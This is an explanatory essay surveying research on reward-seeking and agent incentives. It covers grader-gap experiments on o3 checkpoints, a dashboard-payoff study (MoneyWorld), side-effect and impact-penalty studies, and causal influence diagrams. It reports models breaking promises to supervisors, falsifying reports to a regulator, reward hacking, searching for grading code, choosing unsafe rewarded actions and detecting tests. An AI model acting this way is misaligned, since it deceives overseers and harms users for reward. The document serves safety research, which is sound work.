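Prompts like this one are an unreliable way to measure reward-seeking. The model may not treat the prompt's description of the grader as true, or it may detect a test and do what it infers the real examiner wants. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which also uses odd and even numbers, warns that a model told "odd means shutdown" may not act as if that were true.

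Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the belief into the model. They generated about 4,600 articles, memos and manuals for each false claim, all written as if the claim were true, and trained the model to predict their text. The documents described what a grader or group of people preferred, but not AI models acting on those preferences, which the model might simply have imitated.

Changing one belief isn't enough. A model that learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style may conclude that users prefer it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. In one copy, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer longer loops. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. Then

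grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The researchers also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional European law, and repeated the test for quotation marks and error handling. These style choices have no right answer, so little else would have led the model to change them.

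The researchers applied the method to four saved checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and the law against one another. The growth was clear on short programming problems and on a task that involved breaking a promise, but mixed on two other sets that the researchers examined closely.

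Højmark and colleagues separately examined several other explanations for the growth, including that later checkpoints remembered the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for it. The comparisons without a grader don't alone rule out better memory, because a model that was indifferent between users and leadership would show no gap however well it remembered their preferences.

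### Keeping a promise when the grader rewards honesty

The researchers then used documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| What the documents claimed | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
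|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished, rather than honesty, roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and raised them nearly 70-fold at the late one. With that belief, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, which is close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the belief hardly changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, which involved falsifying reports to a regulator.

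To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For list comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

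Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned to reward hack. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, describes training two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with exploitable rewards. Both learned to hack reliably, including on new tasks with a different structure. For list comprehensions, the average grader gap was 86 points in the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original, and 15 points in the reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5 and 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that training had taught them something broader than particular tricks.

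The method is a kind of intervention test, and it gives good evidence that the late o3 checkpoint used its beliefs about the grader in these tasks. But those beliefs came from the documents, so the results don't show how accurately the model would infer a real grader's preferences. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that OpenAI would add before releasing a model.

Anthropic has looked for information about graders inside its own models. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish easier-to-exploit training environments from harder ones, and this distinction became clearer during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation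 of the grader, its reward fell and its behaviour changed, mostly in style and presentation, so the model was using that representation.

### A payoff on the dashboard

If a model's inputs show what earns reward, the model doesn't have to infer it. Companies may give an AI agent a dashboard with its profits, ratings or sales. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains with such a display. In its simulated workplace, MoneyWorld, each task offers a menu of actions. Every action has a payoff, which serves as the reward, and a true quality, which the researchers measure but don't reward. The details and figures here come second-hand from *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), an AI-generated podcast episode about the paper.

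In the first version, the descriptions of the actions revealed which one paid most. Che and Wu trained one model with the dashboard visible, one with it hidden and one with it showing random figures. All three learned to choose the lucrative actions, and the average quality of their choices fell from about 8.5 to 3. The dashboard made no measurable difference, and editing the displayed balance barely changed the models' choices. This held for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

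In the second version, the style of action that earned the most reward changed from task to task. It could be speed in one task and pleasing the user in another, and only the dashboard showed which. The matching action earned about 14, an honest action that solved the real problem earned about 4, and guessing among the other actions earned less than 3 on average. The honest action was therefore the best choice without the dashboard, and the value of the dashboard's information was about 14 − 4 = 10, compared with zero in the first version.

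A value of 10 means that a model can't get close to the highest reward without reading the display. With a value of zero, a model may still use the display, because training can strengthen the use of either the display or the menu if they carry the same information.

The model trained with a visible dashboard chose the rewarded action in 97% to 100% of cases in kinds of work it had not trained on. When Che and Wu changed the style shown on the dashboard, the model's choice changed to match. When they hid the dashboard, the model chose rewarded actions only about 10% of the time and otherwise returned to the honest one. Models trained with a hidden or random dashboard stayed honest throughout.

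Che and Wu also tested whether the habit would override a model's earlier safety training. They trained the model on tasks such as tutoring and sales, then tested it on decisions in areas such as hiring and healthcare, where one option was safe and several were not. The trained model always chose the safe option unless a dashboard showed which unsafe option was rewarded, in which case it always chose that one. The same happened in several model families.

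In another experiment, the safe action kept its normal payoff, but one unsafe action had about three times that payoff. The money-trained model settled on the unsafe action in all three runs when the dashboard showed this, and in none of three when the dashboard was hidden. A model without the money training settled on it in one of three runs with the dashboard visible, or two of three in a longer test. In each run, the model either found the unsafe action by chance and kept choosing it or never found it, so three runs per condition are weak evidence of how often a model would settle on it.

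The strongest results came from an unusually informative training signal that scored every available action, including those the model hadn't chosen. With the usual signal, which scores only the chosen action, the model followed the dashboard in about 77% to 83% of cases in new kinds of non-safety work. One model with four billion parameters showed no effect until the researchers made its choices more random during training. Every task was a single multiple-choice decision, so the results may not apply to agents that work through long tasks.

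Hiding the dashboard during risky decisions stopped the model's unsafe choices, but they returned as soon as the dashboard reappeared. The model had learned to use the displayed information, and hiding the dashboard did not remove that tendency. Because the dashboard stated what was rewarded, the experiment tests how a model uses this information, not whether it can infer it from indirect evidence.

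### Guessing the purpose of a test

In psychology, demand characteristics are cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose. Someone who guesses that the researchers expect cruelty, for example, may act more cruelly than usual. The experiment then partly measures that guess.

Something similar could happen in language model training. Pretraining teaches the model what AI tests look like and what they usually reward. Cues in a task then let it guess that it is being graded, and on what. If the grader is imperfect, a reply tailored to that guess can score higher than a straightforward attempt at the task, so training strengthens the guessing. This can happen even if the model did not already have reward as a goal, which fits Turner's argument that reward shapes a model's computations without necessarily becoming its goal.

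Work on the same o3 run supports part of this account. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the share of cases in which the model wrote about being evaluated rose from 2.0% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one. The training between those checkpoints focused on capabilities and included no instruction to think about evaluations.

A more worrying interpretation of such behaviour is scheming, in which a model already has its own goals and protects them by behaving well when it is observed. In some of the tests, the model searched its files for the grading program. A scheming model might do this, but so might a model that had only learned that knowing the grading rules leads to higher scores. Højmark and colleagues' measurement can't distinguish between the two, because their definition of reward-seeking includes both models that value the grader's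 approval for itself and models that use it to protect other goals.

MoneyWorld shows that training can make a model follow a displayed payoff even if the model had no scheme to begin with, but this doesn't rule out that the o3 checkpoints had goals of their own. Yudelson and Ivanov's models are another partial comparison. They learned to hack rewards and sought reward more than the original models did, but didn't become egregiously misaligned.

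A third possibility is that the model is only following instructions or trying to please whoever seems to be in charge. That explains some replies to a prompt that mentions a grader, but it fits the document experiments less well, because the late o3 checkpoint often sided with an automatic grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership without being instructed to.

Researchers could test these accounts by removing all signs of evaluation from a task. If guessing about tests depends on cues, it should become rarer, while a model with its own goals might continue to pursue them. Researchers could also try to convince the model that nobody is testing it, though this may be hard with recent models. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a prompt in which a grader and users had conflicting preferences as a test, and wrote its code in the style the users preferred. Researchers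 would also need to find out whether the model believed them, and monitoring may be getting harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that its pre-release tests indicate several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

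## What happens to things the reward leaves out

A chatbot that singles out gullible users earns approval by using a hidden fact about them, although its reward doesn't include their welfare. Agents treat other unrewarded variables differently. Suppose the battery's cooling fans keep a neighbour awake. Her sleep doesn't affect the agent's cash, so training gives the agent no reason to protect or disturb it, and the agent neglects it. Demand is also missing from the reward, but it helps the agent predict prices, so training can teach the agent to use it. If the battery is large enough to move the price, the agent may do so to make more money.

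### Damage that training neither seeks nor avoids

In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh tested whether more skilful agents do less damage to things their reward leaves out. They used SafeLife, a grid world in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for building live cells in marked positions and then reaching an exit. The board also starts with green patterns of live cells, which the reward ignores. The side-effect score compares the green cells with those on a board where the agent never acted. It is 0 if the agent leaves them undisturbed and 1 if it destroys them all.

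| Agent | Training steps | Share of possible reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Deep Q-learning | 5 million | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Deep Q-learning | 10 million | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Deep Q-learning | 30 million | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO | 5 million | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO | 10 million | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO | 30 million | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Every trained agent did far less damage than random actions did, although the reward did not penalize damage. More training reliably raised the reward but did not reliably make the green cells safer. The agent with the lowest side-effect score was one of the worst at its task. PPO agents did the most damage in episodes where they earned a middling reward, and very little where they earned nearly all the available reward. Burden and colleagues suggest that in the middling episodes the agent had only partly learned the task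 and so wandered further. PPO agents that explored more of the board also disturbed more of it.

Variables that the reward leaves out can also improve. In standard simulations of a whole economy, firms set prices and quantities by rules of thumb. In *Emergent Strategic Behaviour in a Macroeconomic Agent-Based Model with Reinforcement Learning*, Delli Gatti, Coletta and colleagues replace some of these firms with agents that learn to maximise profit. *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (2024) reports that in a similar economy, having more profit-trained firms always raised total output, but with some of the learned policies it also made the economy less stable. The firms' rewards contained only profit and included neither total output nor stability.

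### Drawing the routes from action to reward

A causal influence diagram helps to tell these cases apart before anyone trains an agent. Each variable is a node, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Squares mark the agent's decisions and diamonds mark its reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines four properties that a variable can have in such a diagram and proves which patterns of arrows make each one possible. The proofs cover a single decision. To apply them to an agent that acts repeatedly, one can treat the choice of the whole policy as the decision, or fix how the agent will act later.

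| Property | What it means | Pattern in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Seeing the variable before acting would raise the best achievable reward | The variable still tells the agent something about the reward, given its other inputs and its action |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy reacts to changes in the variable | Arrows lead from the variable to the decision through a useful input |
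| Value of control | Choosing the variable's value would raise the best achievable reward | Arrows lead from the variable to the reward |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's action changes its reward by way of the variable | Arrows lead from the decision, through the variable, to the reward |

The tests for a response incentive and for value of control ignore any input that tells the agent nothing useful. The value of information is the quantity defined earlier for the battery's demand forecast, and it applies only to variables that the decision can't affect. The value of control has a similar formula:

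value of control = max over policies and rules for X of E(return) − max over policies of E(return)

A rule for X is any way of setting X that uses only the variables that already influence it.

Demand affects the earlier, current and later prices. An agent trading with a small battery sees the earlier and current prices, and its trade doesn't affect any of the three. The trade affects the agent's cash now and the charge left in the battery, which affects its cash later.

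Demand has value of information in this diagram because it helps predict the later price even when the agent already knows the earlier ones. It also admits a response incentive, because arrows run from demand to the earlier price and from there to the trade. The agent therefore has a reason to respond to demand without ever seeing it. Demand has value of control too, since the agent would earn more if it could raise demand whenever it was about to sell. But it can't, so it has no instrumental control incentive on demand or on the price. It has one only on things it can affect, such as the battery's charge. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of distinction because earlier definitions overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy.

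A large battery adds an arrow from the trade to the price, because its sales lower the price. Suppose the price is 60 if the agent sells nothing and falls by 1 for every 10 units it sells, as in the linear market described earlier. The agent has 400 units and only this hour to sell them. If it sells them all, the price is 20 and it receives 8,000. If it sells only 300, the price is 30 and it receives 9,000. The agent earns more by withholding a quarter of its electricity, and every customer pays 10 more per unit. An agent too small to affect the price would sell everything at 60.

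The large agent also has an incentive to control demand, but only if customers react to prices. For example, if a high price this evening makes a factory move its shift to tomorrow, arrows run from the trade to the price, to tomorrow's demand, to tomorrow's price and to the agent's cash.

| | Small battery | Large battery |
|---|---|---|
| Response incentive on demand | possible | possible |
| Instrumental control incentive on price | ruled out | possible |
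| Instrumental control incentive on later demand | ruled out | possible if customers react to prices |

The tables use the word "possible" because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one is present. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws it has to know what causes what. The tests don't show what a network represents, because a response incentive concerns whether the agent's actions depend on a variable, and an instrumental control incentive concerns one reason its actions might influence that variable.

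They also don't cover every case of pushing. If the fans disturb the neighbour under every profitable way of running the battery, the agent systematically affects her sleep without any incentive to do so.

### When training finds an incentive that its designers meant to hide

An agent can have an incentive without ever learning to act on it. The large battery agent might never discover that withholding increases its reward, because its training method gives it no signal about the effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study how a change of training method can lead a system to act on such an incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the distribution of its own future inputs. A news recommender, for instance, can become more accurate by predicting its readers better, but also by making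 them more predictable or driving the unpredictable ones away.

Krueger and colleagues built a very small test for this, based on the prisoner's dilemma. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current action and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and an agent that always cooperates gets 0. The discount factor is zero, so the agent should maximize only its current reward, which means defecting. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it is increasing its future reward when its designers meant it to ignore the future.

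A basic policy-gradient method almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop that selects among learning agents. They used population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents trained this way often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. Each agent's own learning pushes it towards defecting, but an agent that happens to cooperate scores better than the others, so the outer loop copies it.

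Part of the reason is that the outer loop can optimise reward over more steps than the agents inside it do. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a different outer loop, agents again learned to cooperate if that loop maximised total reward over several steps, but not if it maximised reward over only one. Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, apparently because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit.

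Q-learning could make a similar mistake without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A Q-learning agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly experiences the rewards for defecting twice (−0.5) and cooperating twice (0). It can then value cooperation as highly as defection, even if it ignores future rewards.

The agents in the policy-gradient experiments had no inputs or memory, and their whole policy was one number that set the probability of defecting. Their previous action was a hidden variable that they could neither represent nor use, but some of them still steered it. A probe would have found no representation of that variable in such an agent, because the selection process produced the steering.

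An operator can add an outer loop without noticing. For example, they might train several short-sighted battery agents, so that none of them learns to manipulate prices, and then keep the one that earned the most over a year. This selects for long-term profit, even if it comes from manipulating prices.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing readers a type of article raised their interest in it, and readers used the service more or less depending on how well the top article suited them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, so weak recommenders didn't exploit these changes. Because the researchers built the changes into the simulation,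 the experiment tests whether population-based training increases them, not how large they are among real readers.

One remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of its investment goes to another agent. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in the small test, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and the shortest interval. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

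A system can change its own inputs without doing anything wrong. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a device that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, drivers avoid some of the collisions it predicts, so those predictions turn out to be false.

### Changing what people believe

Prices inform people as well as agents. If a large battery agent buys heavily, the price rises, and a factory manager may wrongly conclude that electricity is scarce and send the night shift home. The agent's reward ignores the false belief it caused. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines such effects as changes in what people or other agents know or believe that the objective doesn't specify. An agent can create a false belief by misinforming someone, by acting in a way that misleads an observer, or by secretly changing something that a person was right about.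 It can also leave people ignorant, for example of where their belongings are after it moves them. Even creating a true belief can do harm, as when an agent gives away a surprise party.

Klassen and colleagues tested a remedy in a simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a human comes in to do something else. The human can't see into closed cupboards and didn't watch the robot. The researchers compared three robots. The first has a reward that ignores the human. The other two get extra reward at the end of their task, in proportion to how well they expect the human to do afterwards. One of these two assumes the human can see everything, and the other takes account of what the human has and hasn't seen. The table shows how much reward the human lost in each case.

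| Situation | Robot ignores the human | Robot assumes the human sees everything | Robot considers what the human has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wants the dishes and will search both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human wants the utensils and will search both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human wants the dishes and will search only one cupboard | can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| Robot may knock over a "wet floor" sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
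| Robot may leave a cupboard of expired food open | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The robot that ignored the human put everything in the cupboard that was quickest to reach. The robot that considered what the human had seen returned each item to its original place because the human would look there first, although this reduced its own reward by 4. It also walked around the sign, so the human did not come to believe the floor was dry. In the expired-food case, a true belief is harmful because the human learns that there is food in the cupboard, eats it and falls ill.

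These experiments assume that the robot sees the whole kitchen and that the human follows one of a set of strategies the researchers wrote by hand. The method discourages a false belief only if it lowers the human's expected reward, so a robot could leave someone deceived indefinitely if the deception did not lower that reward.

### Taking away an input

The obvious way to stop an agent from acting on a variable is to remove the input that reveals it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues consider a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. They assume that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects the grade, and that gender affects neither. The example's diagram therefore allows a response incentive on race, which the model never sees, but not on gender, which is one of its inputs. Removing the high school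 from the inputs stops race from affecting the prediction.

But removing the school also gives race a value of information. When the school was an input, adding race would not have improved the prediction. Now race would help predict the school and therefore the grade, so if another input, such as a postcode, correlates with race, the model will learn to use it.

If an operator hides past prices from the battery agent, the agent can still use its own charge as a proxy, since the charge can reveal whether prices were high recently. Hiding the charge as well would make it hard to trade at all, and hiding everything related to demand would prevent the forecasting that makes the battery useful. Removing an input also doesn't stop an agent from affecting the variable. A large battery's trades still move the price, and withholding is still profitable, even if the agent can't see the price.

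### Adding the missing variable to the reward

An operator could instead add a term for whatever the reward left out. If the large battery agent's reward were its cash minus 200 times the price, it would sell all 400 of its units, though the reward would still omit the neighbour's sleep. The added term works because someone knew that the price mattered, could measure it and had chosen a weight of 200. A lower price is good for customers and bad for the owners of power stations, so choosing the weight also means deciding whose interests count.

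Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, list several reasons why nobody may be able to write a suitable reward term for a variable. There may be no agreed ranking of the variable's possible values, as with users' political opinions, and imposing one may be wrong. The designers may not be able to state a ranking precisely, or to enforce it. Pursuing the variable may even be illegal. Their example is the market price of an asset, because deliberately influencing it may count as manipulation. An agent rewarded for a lower price has a new reason to influence the price.

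A hidden variable adds another difficulty because the reward has to rely on a measurement of it. An agent that loses reward for noise can run its fans more slowly, or run them at full speed when the microphone is off. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call it tampering when an agent inappropriately influences the information its reward function receives about the world.

### Penalising impact in general

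Nobody can list everything a household robot shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore study penalties for changing the world at all:

total reward = r − β × d(new state; baseline state)

Here r is the ordinary reward, d measures how far the new state departs from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot will walk around a vase to avoid the penalty, because the detour reduces r only slightly, but will still break eggs if someone has asked for an omelette.

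The simplest measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. After any irreversible change the answer is no, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, and a robot that has broken one has nothing more to lose. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead:

d = average over all states x of max(R(baseline; x) − R(new state; x), 0)

R is how easily the agent can reach state x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a room contains two vases that the robot can break but not mend. If the robot breaks one, it loses access to half of the room's possible states and d is 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses access to three quarters of them and d is 0.75. The penalty now grows with the damage, though not in proportion. With a hundred vases, breaking the first would still raise d by 0.5, and breaking all the others would add less than another 0.5.

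A related measure, attainable utility, averages how much the change alters the reward the agent could still earn under each of a set of reward functions. It penalises gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, while relative reachability penalises only losses.

The baseline can also create bad incentives. If the baseline is the robot's starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the robot takes the dish off the belt because eating the sushi can't be undone. In Shah and colleagues' work, a robot that lost reward for any departure from the initial state immediately broke a moving toy train, which kept the train in place.

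If the baseline is instead the world in which the robot never acted, the robot may undo what it was rewarded for. A robot that earns reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt may then put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, and simulating what would follow in either case. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all of these failures in small grid worlds. The researchers don't claim a complete solution, since there may be bad incentives they haven't thought of.

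These penalties discourage helpful changes as well as harmful ones. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, the toy train stops unless the robot gives it a new battery. People want the train to run, but this time the robot is rewarded only for reaching a door. Both the robot that avoided change and the robot with a relative-reachability penalty let the train stop, because using up a battery counted as a side effect.

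In the electricity market, withholding power one evening raises prices for an hour before the market recovers. A penalty based only on lost possibilities would therefore be small, even though customers paid more. Any such penalty also requires an estimate of the state, because an agent that can't observe demand or a manager's beliefs must infer them before it can calculate how much it has changed them.

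### Removing one route to reward

Farquhar and colleagues leave the variable out of the reward and try to remove the agent's reason to influence it. They call part of the state delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A path-specific objective gives the agent credit only for the effects of its action that don't pass through the delicate part:

score of action a = return if the agent takes a, but delicate variables take the values they would have had under a default action

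An agent trained on this score provably has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate variables, because the diagram that describes its training has no path from the action through them to the reward.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe a design of this kind for a system that recommends posts. If the system is rewarded for clicks, it may get more reward by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. The proposed design instead rewards the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so changing the user doesn't increase the reward. The separate model must predict what the user would click with those original preferences. If its training data already reflect the influence of earlier posts, the system again has an incentive to change users.

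In the battery example, the delicate variable is the price and the default action is to sell nothing, which leaves the price at 60. The operator therefore credits the agent with 60 for each unit it sells, whatever the market pays. The agent no longer gains by withholding units, so it sells all 400.

The real price then falls to 20. Although the agent has no incentive to influence the price, it moves it by 40, further than the agent that withheld. It also earns 8,000 in real cash instead of 9,000, and it would go on selling even if the price fell below what the electricity would be worth the next day. According to Farquhar and colleagues, removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. The price here is not stable because the market has one very large seller. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that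 people's political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, but proving that something is stable remains an open problem.

The method also requires knowing what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't reveal the quantities involved, except for effects over a single step. The operator would need a trustworthy causal model of the market that includes the hidden demand.

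### When inferring a hidden variable does harm

Inferring hidden facts is an ordinary and often desirable skill. Drivers use it when they infer ice from the way a car ahead slides. A battery agent that recognises high demand sells when electricity is scarce, and in the simulated neighbourhood described earlier, agents trained only to lower their own buildings' bills also reduced the community's peaks. The kitchen robot avoided harm only because it took account of what the human couldn't see. Everitt, Carey and colleagues add that designers sometimes want a response incentive, for example when an AI system should react to its shutdown button.

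Shah and colleagues use inference to fill the gaps in a reward. A room that people have lived in reflects what they want. If a vase stands unbroken beside a path that someone has walked many times, that person probably took care not to break it. Their algorithm infers from the state of the room when the robot arrives which preferences would have led people to leave it that way, and adds these to the stated reward. The robot then walked around the vase, kept a toy train supplied with batteries and picked apples after seeing a basket that held some, all without instructions. It still broke a vase that stood far from anyone's usual route, because that vase's survival was no evidence that anyone cared about it. The method also relied on a hand-written list of relevant features.

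The large battery harms customers because of its size, which shows that an agent's knowledge isn't always the cause of harm. Suppose the agent has to decide how much to sell before it sees the price, and that without its sales the price would be 60 or 40 with equal probability, depending on demand. If it doesn't know demand, its best choice is to sell 250 of its 400 units, and the price is 35 or 15. If it does know, it sells 300 or 200, and the price is 30 or 20. Knowing demand earns it 250 more on average, while the price still averages 25 and varies less. Customers are worse off than if the agent sold everything, when the price would be 20 or 0, but hiding demand from the agent wouldn't help them.

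The chatbots that encouraged gullible users are different because, in the worked example, bad advice increased the reward only if the model could identify the 2% of users who were gameable. Inferring a hidden variable does this kind of harm when the reward diverges from people's interests in only some cases and the variable reveals which ones. The same applies to an agent that can infer whether anybody is auditing the accounts.

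Before deciding whether to restrict what an agent can infer, a developer can compare outcomes for the people affected when the agent has the information and when it doesn't. Those for whom the agent's best action changes should be counted separately, because an average over all users could hide the harm to 2% of them. If the harm remains without the information, as it does with the large battery, the developer has to limit the agent's actions or change the reward for them.
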